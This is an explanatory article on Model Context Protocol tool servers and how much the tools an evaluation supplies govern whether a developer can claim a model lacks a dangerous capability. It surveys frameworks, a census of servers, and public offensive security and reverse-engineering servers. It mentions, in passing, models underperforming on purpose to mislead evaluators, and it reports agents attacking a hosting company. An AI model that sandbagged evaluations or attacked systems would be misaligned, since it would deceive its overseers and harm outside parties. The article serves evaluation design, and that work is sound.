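# Model Context Protocol tool servers and the tools a dangerous-capability evaluation must include

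## What a tool server is and how an inability claim depends on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools to an AI system over MCP. The tool can be nearly anything that runs on a computer, such as a calendar, a company database, a network scanner, a suite for reverse-engineering compiled software, or a collection of protein records. Anyone can download these servers from public repositories, which held 177,436 tools by February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026).

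Developers of large AI models also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network. When a model does badly, its developer may make an inability claim, arguing that the model is safe in that respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. This claim can be no more reliable than the test, and in every test the evaluators choose which tools the model gets. If they gave it only a command line, while anyone else can connect the same model to a ready-made reverse-engineering server, the test may have understated what the model can do. Whether it did depends on what the server adds, which varies widely between servers.

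### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or query a database. For it to take actions, someone has to write a program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model a task, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to call one of the tools with certain arguments. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit.

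An agent is a language model run in such a loop. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) define an agent in much the same way, as software that accesses a model, has tools to act with, and turns the model's output into actions in a loop. They note that this definition fits both a script of a few dozen lines and a commercial coding assistant.

The harness is the software around the model in an evaluation. It consists of the prompts, the loop, the tools, any memory that carries notes between steps, the limits on time and steps, and the computing environment (which programs are installed and whether the machine can reach the internet). Any of these can determine the result. For example, every model will fail a task that takes 50 steps if the limit is 30.

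A plain shell is a harness whose main tool is a command line on a machine with standard programs installed. A command line is very general, because an agent can use it to write and run its own code, start any program on the machine and, if the network is open, download more. Much of the disagreement over tool servers is about how much they add to a plain shell.

MCP itself began as a way to save labour. Connecting *n* AI models to *m* data sources used to take up to *n* × *m* separate connectors, while a shared standard brings the number closer to *n* + *m*, as the Japanese trade site @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special") explains. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released the result as open source on 25 November. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In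 December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. The newest version of the specification carries the date 28 July 2026. By late November 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, developers were downloading the official programming kits more than 700 million times a month, against some 90 million a year earlier. (Downloads are a poor proxy for users, since automated systems fetch the same package again and again, but the direction is clear enough.)

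The *n* + *m* arrangement is useful for evaluations because a server written for one company's chat application will generally also work with another company's model, or inside an evaluation harness that supports the protocol.

### One exchange, message by message

An MCP exchange involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the model and keeps the conversation, such as a desktop assistant or an evaluation harness. It contains a separate client for each server, and each client handles the messages with its server. The server runs as a process on the same machine or as a remote service. It should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation, according to the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The messages are in JSON-RPC, a text format that lets one program call a named function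 in another.

Until July 2026, a client connecting to, for example, a server that looks up proteins in a database had to begin with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version and the features it supported, and the server replied with its own. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the current version drops the handshake. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a `_meta` field. A client can optionally call `server/discover` to get the server's details in advance. Older software still works in many cases, because Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript kit handles both styles by default.

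So the first message can simply be a request for the list of tools. The samples here leave out `_meta` to keep them short:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server replies with a description of each tool it offers, in this case only one:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "tools": [{
     "name": "get_protein",
     "description": "Return the name, organism and length of a protein",
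     "inputSchema": {
       "type": "object",
       "properties": {
         "accession": {"type": "string",
                       "description": "Database number of the protein"}},
       "required": ["accession"]}}],
   "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "public"}}
```

The name identifies the tool, and the description states its purpose in ordinary English. The input schema lists the arguments and their types, and marks which ones a call must include. (The last line sets how long the client may keep the list before requesting it again.) The host gives the model the tool's details along with the user's question. Unless the model knows the underlying database from its training, it has no other information about the tool, so a careless description can make a good tool useless.

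Now a student asks how long the alpha chain of human haemoglobin is. The model produces a request for `get_protein` with the right database number, and the client sends it on:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_protein",
            "arguments": {"accession": "P69905"}}}
```

The server queries the database and returns the result:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
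 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "Hemoglobin subunit alpha, Homo sapiens, 142 amino acids"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The host adds that line of text to the conversation, and on the next pass through the loop the model can answer the student.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In one, the request itself is faulty, for instance because it names a tool that does not exist. In the other, the request is sound but the tool fails, for instance because a date is in the wrong format. The specification recommends that clients pass tool failures on to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again. MCP has no sessions, so for tools that must keep something open between calls, such as a database transaction, the specification advises that the server return an identifier, which the model must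 then supply with each later call.

Both details matter in an evaluation. If the harness discards error messages, or loses an identifier when it trims old output to save space, a capable model will fail for reasons unrelated to its capability. The protocol doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the exchange of messages and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". An evaluator who reports only that the model "had MCP tools" therefore leaves most of the harness undescribed.

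### What a server can supply

The most obvious contribution of a tool server is that it can give an agent access to software, data or equipment it did not have, such as a commercial analysis package, a database behind a login, or a laboratory instrument. Without the server or another way to reach these resources, certain tasks are impossible however good the model is.

A server can also offer a simpler interface to something the agent could already reach. An agent with a command line and unrestricted network access could query a public protein database directly, but it would have to work out how to format the web request and then find one number in a long record. The `get_protein` tool needs only a single call with one labelled argument. This saves steps and leaves fewer chances for mistakes, so it should help weaker models more than stronger ones, though experiments are needed to measure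 how much it helps.

Finally, a server can contain expert procedure, meaning knowledge of which steps to take in what order, which settings to use, and which outputs to distrust. The procedure may be in the server's code, so that one call runs a whole sequence of analyses. More recently, servers have also been able to supply it as text. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers supply "skills" along with their tools. Anthropic defines a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that the model loads when a task needs it. The announced examples are harmless (one from Shopify helps a merchant design and update an online store), but a skill could equally contain a penetration tester's working method.

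A server's contribution depends on the harness it joins. For example, a protein server with its own copy of the database gives a model access to that data on a machine with no internet connection, but only makes the data more convenient to use on a machine with an open connection.

Many servers only wrap an existing command-line program. They build a command from the arguments of a call, run it and return the output. An agent with a shell could run the same command itself if the program is installed on its machine. These thin servers are common because they are easy to write. The first design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that servers should be easy to build, and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, attributes the protocol's rapid spread to how little it takes to turn an existing database, shell or online service into a server. Some servers offer the shell itself as a tool.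 Padilla confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and counted 687 tool instances among them that expose shell execution without access controls. Such a tool gives an agent that already has a command line the use of another machine, but no new kind of action.

The number of available servers is therefore a poor guide to how far a plain-shell test falls short. One server that gives access to a program missing from the test machine may matter more than a hundred that wrap programs already on it.

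### From a failed test to an inability claim

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, for example by writing better prompts, allowing more attempts or supplying better tools. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this, so the test result falls below what the model could do. (MCP uses "elicitation" for something unrelated, a server's request for more information from the user.)

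Elicitation matters so much to inability claims because passing and failing a test are not equally informative. Write *s*(*M*, *H*) for the share of tasks that model *M* solves in harness *H*. The evaluators pick one harness, *H*₀, and measure *s*(*M*, *H*₀). But the inability claim is about other people. It rests on a threat model, a stated account of who might misuse the model, with what skill and resources, to do what. Those people will use whichever harness works best for them, so the quantity of interest is the highest *s*(*M*, *H*) over all the harnesses they could put together. Call that set 𝓗. As long as *H*₀ is itself in the set,

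max over *H* in 𝓗 of *s*(*M*, *H*) ≥ *s*(*M*, *H*₀).

The measured score is a lower bound, so a high score shows that the model has the capability. A low score supports an inability claim only if there is further reason to think *H*₀ performs nearly as well as the best harness in 𝓗.

When somebody publishes a new server, 𝓗 grows, so the maximum can rise but cannot fall, while the evaluators' figure stays where it was on the day of the test. The maximum will probably hardly change if the server only wraps a program that *H*₀ already included, but the old figure may no longer mean much if the server adds something that *H*₀ lacked. A server with expert procedure built in still counts, even though it replaces some of the model's own reasoning, because somebody who misuses the model benefits from both.

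In a hypothetical case, evaluators want to know whether a model can find security flaws in compiled software when only the machine code is available. They give it 20 tasks in a plain shell with no internet connection. The model solves 2, and the evaluators conclude in their draft report that it cannot do this kind of work.

A colleague then reads the logs and finds that in 14 of the 18 failures, the model tried to start a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something close to readable source code. The machine did not have one, so the model fell back on reading raw machine instructions and ran out of steps. The evaluators connect a server that offers a free decompiler, change nothing else and run the 20 tasks again. This time the model solves 13. Most of the failures in the first run were therefore due to the harness rather than the model.

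To test whether the improvement came from the server or the decompiler, the evaluators try a third run. They remove the server, install the same decompiler on the machine and let the model operate it from the command line. The model solves 12 of the 20 tasks, and with so few tasks, a difference of one from the run with the server is noise. The first harness lacked the decompiler, and the server was just one way to provide it.

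If the score had stayed at 2 or 3 in both later runs, the draft's conclusion would have been much better supported, at least for decompilers. The evaluators would still have to ask what other tools the people in their threat model could attach.

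## What published frameworks require of the tools in an evaluation

How many other tools evaluators have to try depends partly on the framework they follow. Frameworks use one or more of three standards: evaluators must supply the best tools available, the tools a realistic attacker would have, or the tools ordinary users will probably connect. The choice matters because a new server can raise one standard without changing another.

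### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model needs special safeguards. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards during development as well.

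In its evaluations, OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Evaluators use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds" (the software around the model). OpenAI also adjusts the effort to the access attackers will have. For example, evaluators should fine-tune the model (train it further) if OpenAI plans to release its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

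"Scaffold" overlaps in meaning with "harness" but has no fixed scope. Read narrowly, it covers the prompts, the loop and the memory, but doesn't specify which programs are installed on the test machine. The evaluators in the decompiler example could have had an excellent scaffold in this sense and still missed most of what the model could do. OpenAI's stated purpose counts against the narrow reading, since an attacker will install any program that helps.

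OpenAI calls any single round of elicitation a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing "as needed". This commitment would seem to cover a server that gave agents a substantially new ability, but it has no trigger or deadline. OpenAI has a firmer rule for changes to its own products. A model comes back under the Framework if a significant new feature means the existing report on its capabilities is no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI would therefore have a clearer duty to retest after connecting its own product to a new class of tools than after a third party published the same tools as a server.

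*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that evaluations give a lower bound on capability but objects that the whole point of running them is to get an upper bound. It is right that a claim of inability needs an upper bound. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company meets Californian and EU law, comes closer to addressing this objection. It repeats the lower-bound wording but adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Both statements can be true if the evaluators have separate grounds for thinking their harness was close to the best one and leave a margin for any remaining shortfall. OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" and reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

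### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has more precise wording on tools. According to the Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

Under Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, companies that have signed the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The appendix lists tools separately from scaffolding among the things to adapt, which rules out the narrow reading that OpenAI's wording allows.

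The appendix then requires signatories to match at least the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the expected use of the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Signatories work out the expected use from the integrations into AI systems that they are planning or considering. They also consider integrations already in use for similar models, if they know of these and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model.

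That last condition covers many uses of tool servers. Suppose a developer learns that people routinely connect a competitor's model to a reverse-engineering server. MCP was built so that the same server would work with other companies' models, so the developer would find it hard to exclude a similar use of its own model and has to provide equivalent tool access in its evaluation. This applies even without evidence that the people using the server are malicious. The European Commission cites this part of Appendix 3.2 among the provisions that deal with a model's autonomy and its use in agents, so it is reasonable to apply it to agents' tools.

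The word "equivalent" is open to interpretation, however. A developer could argue that a command line with the same reverse-engineering program installed is equivalent to the server. Whether that is true depends on the program and the model.

Signatories must also give their evaluators enough time and engineering support. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. It also covers finding software bugs that artificially lower a model's score. Twenty days is enough to connect and debug a few servers, but not hundreds.

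Outside organisations have begun to turn the Code into checklists. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has drafted an example framework that requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with the published practice of eight developers. It records measures including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and success rates over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both measures give a model more chances to succeed with the tools it has, but neither makes up for a missing program.

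### American and British guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft with no legal force. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the institute, describes its contents as voluntary best practices.

The institute recommends that developers maximise a model's performance on evaluation tasks through prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning "or other means". If a threat actor could put more effort or resources into the model than the evaluators did, it recommends that the evaluators account for the gap when they interpret the results. So an evaluator without a licence for a commercial analysis suite can still report a result, provided the conclusion allows for attackers who have one. The draft does not specify how large the allowance should be.

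The draft also suggests that when a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tests a model's safeguards with fewer resources than real attackers would have, developers can compensate by giving the team other resources or making its task easier. Evaluators could compensate for missing tools in the same way. If they cannot supply the decompiler, they could give the model the decompiled code and test only the steps that follow.

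The draft also describes a kind of evidence that depends less on tools. Weak performance on a subtask, or on a task much easier than the dangerous one, can indicate that the model would fail at the whole. One example is spotting security flaws in short snippets of code. A model that reads the snippet and still misses the flaw hasn't failed for want of a decompiler. (A server might offer an automatic flaw-finder, though, so even this evidence is not entirely safe from the objection.)

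The UK AI Security Institute sets the most open-ended standard. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities and to uncover the full range of what people can use them to achieve. The institute counts external tool access among the ways to improve a model after training. This standard comes closest to asking for a model's maximum performance over all harnesses, which is what an inability claim is about.

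### The argument from availability

MCP does not appear in the elicitation passages of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the EU Code or the American draft. If these texts require tool servers, they do so through their general wording. The argument for that has three steps:

1. A harness must match what the people in the threat model could assemble.
2. Tool servers cut the time, money and skill needed to assemble a harness with specialised tools.
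3. A harness without such servers therefore understates the risk.

The frameworks support the opening premise fairly directly. The Code requires signatories to match misuse actors, OpenAI aims to match the high end of them, and the American institute wants evaluators to allow for any shortfall. The premise about cost is plausible for many servers because someone else has already written the connecting code and anyone can download it.

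But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone. It also needs the tools to raise the model's score, and it needs the cost to have been what kept the actor from using them. A little notation helps with the second condition. Let *c*(*H*) be the cost of assembling harness *H*, in money, time and skill together, and let *b* be the budget of a particular actor. The best result that the actor can get from model *M* is

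*F*(*b*) = max of *s*(*M*, *H*) over all *H* with *c*(*H*) ≤ *b*.

A server that only makes an existing tool easier to connect lowers *c*(*H*) for some harnesses but does not change how well the model performs in any of them. *F*(*b*) can therefore rise only for actors whose budget is at least the new cost but below the old one.

Suppose an analysis program has only a graphical interface, and connecting it to an agent takes a skilled programmer ten days. The model solves 3 of 20 tasks without the program and 11 with it. A well-funded group can take the ten days and reach 11, but a lone amateur with a free weekend can reach only 3. If somebody then publishes a server that connects the program in an hour, the amateur can reach 11 too, while the group's best result stays the same.

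An evaluation meant to represent the well-funded group should have included the program even before the server existed, and the omission is harder to excuse now that the server is out. An evaluation meant to represent the amateur was adequate without the program until the server came out, but is now out of date. The server's release therefore changes the available tools most for threat models with unskilled actors, and least for those with states or organised groups.

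| Standard for tools | Where it appears | When a new server raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best available | OpenAI, European Commission, AI Security Institute | When agents can do something with it that they could not do, or did worse, with any earlier tool |
| Realistic attacker | OpenAI, European Commission, U.S. AI Safety Institute | When an actor in the threat model lacked the means to connect the tool before |
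| Expected use | European Commission | When people use it with similar models and the developer knows |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The American draft distinguishes a lone actor with limited expertise from a trained scientist and from an organised group. It lists the ability to develop tooling as one of the ways they differ, but an amateur can download a server that someone else has built.

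OpenAI's threshold also compares the novice with a baseline of someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline includes a database that was public in 2021 but not a server published in 2026 that lets an agent search it, so whatever the novice gains from using the two together counts as help from the model.

### Whether a plain shell is enough

An evaluator could answer that a plain shell already gives the agent the programs that the servers wrap. For the many servers that are thin wrappers, this is a good answer if the program is on the test machine. It also fits the Code's wording, since a command line with the same program may well count as equivalent tool access.

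If the program is missing but the machine has an open internet connection, the agent may still be able to get it. It has to realise what it needs, find it, install it and learn to use it, all within its limits on time and steps. Strong models routinely do this with free software, but skill at the command line will not get them a paid licence or an account on a closed database.

Without an internet connection, the answer fails for every program the evaluators did not install. This matters more now because developers are cutting their test machines off from the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security requirements apply to the environments where it trains and evaluates frontier models.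 The strictest level covers all workloads involving its Astra models and all other cyber-related work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded by November that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Network barriers cut whole computing clusters used for that training off from the outside.

These precautions are sensible, but they move the test further from an attacker's conditions. An attacker's agent can download a missing program mid-task, while an agent in a sealed environment has to do without it or write a substitute. The sealed agent might manage to write a small utility, but trying to write a substitute for a mature decompiler could easily use up the time meant for the task.

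Evaluators can still supply tools to an isolated machine. Before sealing it, they can install programs, copy a public database onto it, or set up a local imitation of an online service. A tool server that runs as a process on the same machine needs internet access only if the tool behind it does. Servers that pass requests to a company's online service are harder to reproduce. If evaluators can't reproduce one, they should follow the American draft's advice and account for its absence in their conclusion.

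Whether a plain shell can stand in for the relevant servers therefore depends on whether the programs and data behind them were on the test machine or within its reach, in a form the model could operate from a command line. Evaluators can check whether they were there by taking an inventory of the machine. To find out whether the model could operate them about as well as through a server, evaluators have to run it both with the servers and with only a shell.

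### Whether tools must first prove their worth

Another way to limit the requirement is to include only tools shown to change results. Some limit is unavoidable because nobody could test every public tool. Even a shortlist of 20 servers allows over a million combinations (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and an evaluator with 20 business days can try only a handful.

OpenAI's wording fits this rule fairly well. If the best scaffold is the one in which the model scores highest, a tool that never raises the score does not help make it the best. The Code fits the rule less well. Signatories must minimise the *risk* of under-elicitation, and some of that risk remains if a tool is never tried. They must also match the expected use of the model, whether or not there is evidence that the tools improve anything, so a signatory could not leave out a widely used server merely because no one had measured its effect.

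The rule is also hard to apply when nobody has shown that a server helps, because careful experiments may have found no effect or there may have been no experiments. Only careful experiments that found no effect support leaving the server out, and their results may not hold for later models. A newer model may use a complicated tool well even if its predecessor couldn't, and a stronger model may no longer need a convenience that helped a weaker one.

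A better filter is to ask whether a tool could change the *conclusion*. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, levels of performance at which a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Call such a level τ, and let Δ be the largest improvement that the untested tools could plausibly bring. Leaving them out is harmless to the inability claim if

*s*(*M*, *H*₀) + Δ < τ.

Suppose the threshold is 10 tasks out of 20, and experience with similar tools suggests that the missing servers could add at most 4. A model that solves 1 task in a plain shell would then solve at most 5 with the servers, so the evaluators can leave them out and explain why in a sentence. A model that solves 8 could reach 12, so the evaluators have to run the test with the servers or give up the claim that the model is below the threshold.

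The weak point is the estimate of Δ. Evaluators can base it on experiments with earlier models, or on logs of how often the agent tried to use a program it did not have. In the decompiler example, most of the failures had the same cause, so Δ may have been very large. An unsupported low estimate would bring back the original problem.

This reply therefore depends on whether the tools would raise this model's score on these tasks enough to reach the threshold. General findings about tool servers can inform the estimate, but a server that doesn't improve scores on most tasks may still improve them a lot on the few that matter.

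### The inability claims that remain

The introduction to OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework said that the company had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under Version 2, fell below the High threshold in all three areas. At that time, OpenAI could still claim inability for everything it had tested.

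That position no longer holds in cybersecurity for OpenAI's strongest model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Less than a month later, it placed the model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI now believes that Astra, given "the right tools and access", can find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them on its own. Missing tools cannot undermine this finding, since better tools could only have made the model look more capable.

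Because OpenAI can't argue that Astra is incapable of causing harm, its safety case relies on monitoring, training the model to behave as intended, and security measures that limit what it can reach. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards.

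Developers still claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities, but in narrower cases. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical, so its earlier models remain below that level in cybersecurity.

Claims about these highest levels depend on tools more than the claims of 2025 did. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber level partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do. One of two ways a model can reach the Critical level in biology is if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A test without such tools cannot show that a model falls below either level. Anthropic's claim about novel weapons concerns specialist scientific work, in which researchers routinely use databases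 and design software, so the tools available to the model in the test matter there too.

A developer can also extend an inability claim to a less capable model without fully testing it. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it distils or fine-tunes a new model from one that it found to be below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Under the EU Code, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that could materially increase the risk. Those differences can include access to tools. A developer who relies on this route therefore has to check which tools people can now connect to the new model, because the reference model's evaluation may predate the relevant servers.

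## Security and reverse-engineering servers available to anyone

Evaluators need a dated inventory to find out which servers have appeared since a model's last evaluation. The inventory lists every server that anyone could download on a given day, along with its version and the program or data it connects to. The date is essential because the supply grows fast. Stein's census found about 4,888 public tools in January 2025 and 36 times as many 13 months later.

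### How Stein counted the servers

Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (a project's introductory page). Stein then added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from two popular lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates.

Stein then removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred (bookmarked). A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked that each remaining entry was an actual server and not documentation or unrelated code. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with an average of nine tools each.

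It is much harder to count how often people use the tools. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, but Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures from NPM and PyPI, the standard public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. A download is an installation, after which an agent might call the server a thousand times or never. Thirteen servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, so one popular browser tool could change the total more than all the security servers together.

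These figures probably omit many security servers. Users who follow the instructions for GhidraMCP, a reverse-engineering server described below, install it directly from GitHub, and Stein's data exclude installations from source code. Other people install security servers from Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers with its own package library. A low download count is therefore weak evidence that few people use a security server.

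Stein also could not see private tools and so treats the totals as a lower bound. That bound may become less informative as AI systems write more of the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Someone who can't find a suitable server can now have an agent write one, and Stein accepts that the method will stop being useful if agents routinely build tools as they need them.

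### From a census to a shortlist

Stein's census labels one group of servers "Security", but the group would make a poor shortlist. Software grouped the servers by the similarity of their descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named each group from its ten most common terms and five sample descriptions, so the "Security" label could cover defensive products as well as attack tools. Stein doesn't give the group's size. Each group had to contain at least 0.3% of the servers, which would be about 58 if the software grouped all 19,388, but the "Security" group could be much larger. A quarter of the servers did not fit into any group.

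Stein's separate classification by type of work puts GhidraMCP under scientific research and technical analysis, so an evaluator who looked only through the servers for IT systems would have missed it.

A better approach is to start from the dangerous task. Evaluators list the programs a human specialist would use for it, then search for each program's name together with "MCP". Someone still has to read the results, because a matching title may not mean that an agent can use the program. For example, a search for Burp Suite, a program that testers use to inspect and alter web traffic, turns up *MCP in Burp Suite* (Kirkpatrick, 2026). It describes an extension that Kirkpatrick, who works at the security firm TrustedSec, built to help human testers find and probe other people's MCP servers. The extension does not give an agent access to Burp, though the title may suggest that it does.

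The next step is to group the remaining servers by the program behind them, since several often wrap the same one. For each server the inventory should record:

- the exact version and the date of its release;
- the programs it needs, and whether they come with it;
- the licence of the server and, separately, that of the program behind it;
- whether it works without an internet connection;
- any default settings that hide or disable tools.

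Evaluators should keep a copy of the software and its documentation too, because both change. Stein saved the descriptions of older servers on 1 October 2025 and those of newer ones on 1 February 2026, so the census misses any tools that the older projects added after 1 October. With a shortlist of perhaps 20 servers, evaluators can recheck them all before each evaluation.

Evaluators should also look beyond official products, because waiting for an official release may put them months behind the people in the threat model. Stein found an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own application and eight months before OpenAI did. Security servers have followed a similar pattern. One for operating Kali came out in April 2025, and Kali's developers packaged it that September.

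### Servers for a single program

The simplest servers connect an agent to one program. At least two do this for Metasploit, a framework that testers use to run ready-made attacks on known flaws. Kali offers one called MetasploitMCP, and Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, released another in May 2026.

Rapid7's official Metasploit server has eight tools, which search the framework's modules and retrieve recorded information about machines, services and vulnerabilities. The first version is read-only, but Rapid7 plans to add tools that run modules in a later release. An agent with a command line and a copy of Metasploit can already run those modules, so a harness that offered Metasploit only through this version of the server would understate what the model could do.

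### Bundles of security tools

Other servers offer many programs at once. Yousof Nahya released MCP-Kali-Server on 8 April 2025, according to Playbooks' *Kali Linux Penetration Testing Tools MCP server* (2025). The server connects an AI application to the terminal of a Linux machine, where the model can run network scanners, password crackers or any other command-line program.

MCP-Kali-Server adds almost nothing for an agent that already has a shell on the same machine. In Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026), the user asks for a scan of a test website, and the log shows that the server just ran Nmap, a standard network scanner, with one option. But that user was working in Claude Desktop, a chat application, on a Mac, rather than with an agent that had a shell. The server let the application operate a second computer full of security tools, and the user could do all of this for free at the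 time. MCP-Kali-Server therefore does much more to help an amateur get a harness than to raise the score of an agent in a plain shell.

Kali Linux's package page *hexstrike-ai*, last updated on 19 June 2026, describes version 6.0 of HexStrike AI as a system of several autonomous agents with "intelligent decision-making". The server's startup message advertises more than 150 "integrated modules". If the decision-making works as described, HexStrike helps to choose which program to run next, so it contains expert procedure as well as wrappers.

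Most of the modules must depend on programs installed separately, so the package provides less than their number suggests. It takes up 2.75 MB once installed, far too little for 150 security programs. Installing it also installs ten other packages, but most of these are general Python software. The main exceptions are mitmproxy, which intercepts web traffic, and pwntools, a library for writing exploits.

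By default, HexStrike's client stops waiting for a request after 300 seconds. A thorough scan of a large network can take longer, and an evaluator who did not know about the limit might blame the model for the resulting failure.

### Interfaces to analysis suites

Reverse-engineering suites are large programs for studying software without its source code. They include a decompiler and keep a database of the software's functions, variables and text, to which an analyst gradually adds names and notes. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency developed, is free. IDA Pro is a commercial alternative.

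A developer known as LaurieWired published GhidraMCP in March 2025. It lets an agent decompile a program, list its functions and imports, and rename items as it works out their purpose. The current version can also run without Ghidra's graphical interface, which makes it easier to use on a test machine with no screen.

Several other developers have since built their own servers. *PyGhidra-MCP* is designed mainly for use without Ghidra's graphical interface. Its PyPI page describes three features that go well beyond starting a decompiler. The server keeps the analysed program loaded between calls, so the agent doesn't have to wait for Ghidra to start each time. It can decompile several functions in one call and show where other code uses them. It can also search the decompiled code by meaning, so an agent could look for the code that checks a password without knowing the function's name.

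An agent with Ghidra and a shell could reproduce much of this, since Ghidra has a Python interface and a capable model can write scripts for it, but doing so would use some of the agent's time and steps. By default, the server starts answering requests before it has finished analysing and indexing a program, so an agent that searches too early might find nothing and wrongly conclude that nothing is there.

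RE-MCP, by Joe Sylve, works with either Ghidra or IDA Pro. The server is free, but the IDA version needs IDA Pro 9 or later with a valid licence, according to PyPI's *RE-MCP* page. The inventory should therefore record the licences for both the server and the reverse-engineering program it uses. A missing licence may also constrain evaluators more than criminals, who can use a pirated copy.

The main analysis tools in RE-MCP have the same names, arguments and output format in IDA and Ghidra, so an evaluator who has only Ghidra can test an agent with nearly the same interface that an IDA owner would have. But only the IDA version includes procedures that guide the model through surveying an unfamiliar program or analysing one function from start to finish. It also has a tool for running arbitrary scripts inside IDA, which is off by default. Evaluators who used RE-MCP's default settings would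 be testing a less powerful version than an experienced attacker would use.

### What Kali Linux packages

Kali Linux has added several of these servers to its package library. The Kali Linux (2025) announcement of version 2025.3, which Kali's release history dates to 23 September 2025, lists MCP-Kali-Server among ten new tools. HexStrike AI followed in Kali Linux 2025.4 (2025) on 12 December, and MetasploitMCP in Kali Linux 2026.1 (2026) on 24 March 2026.

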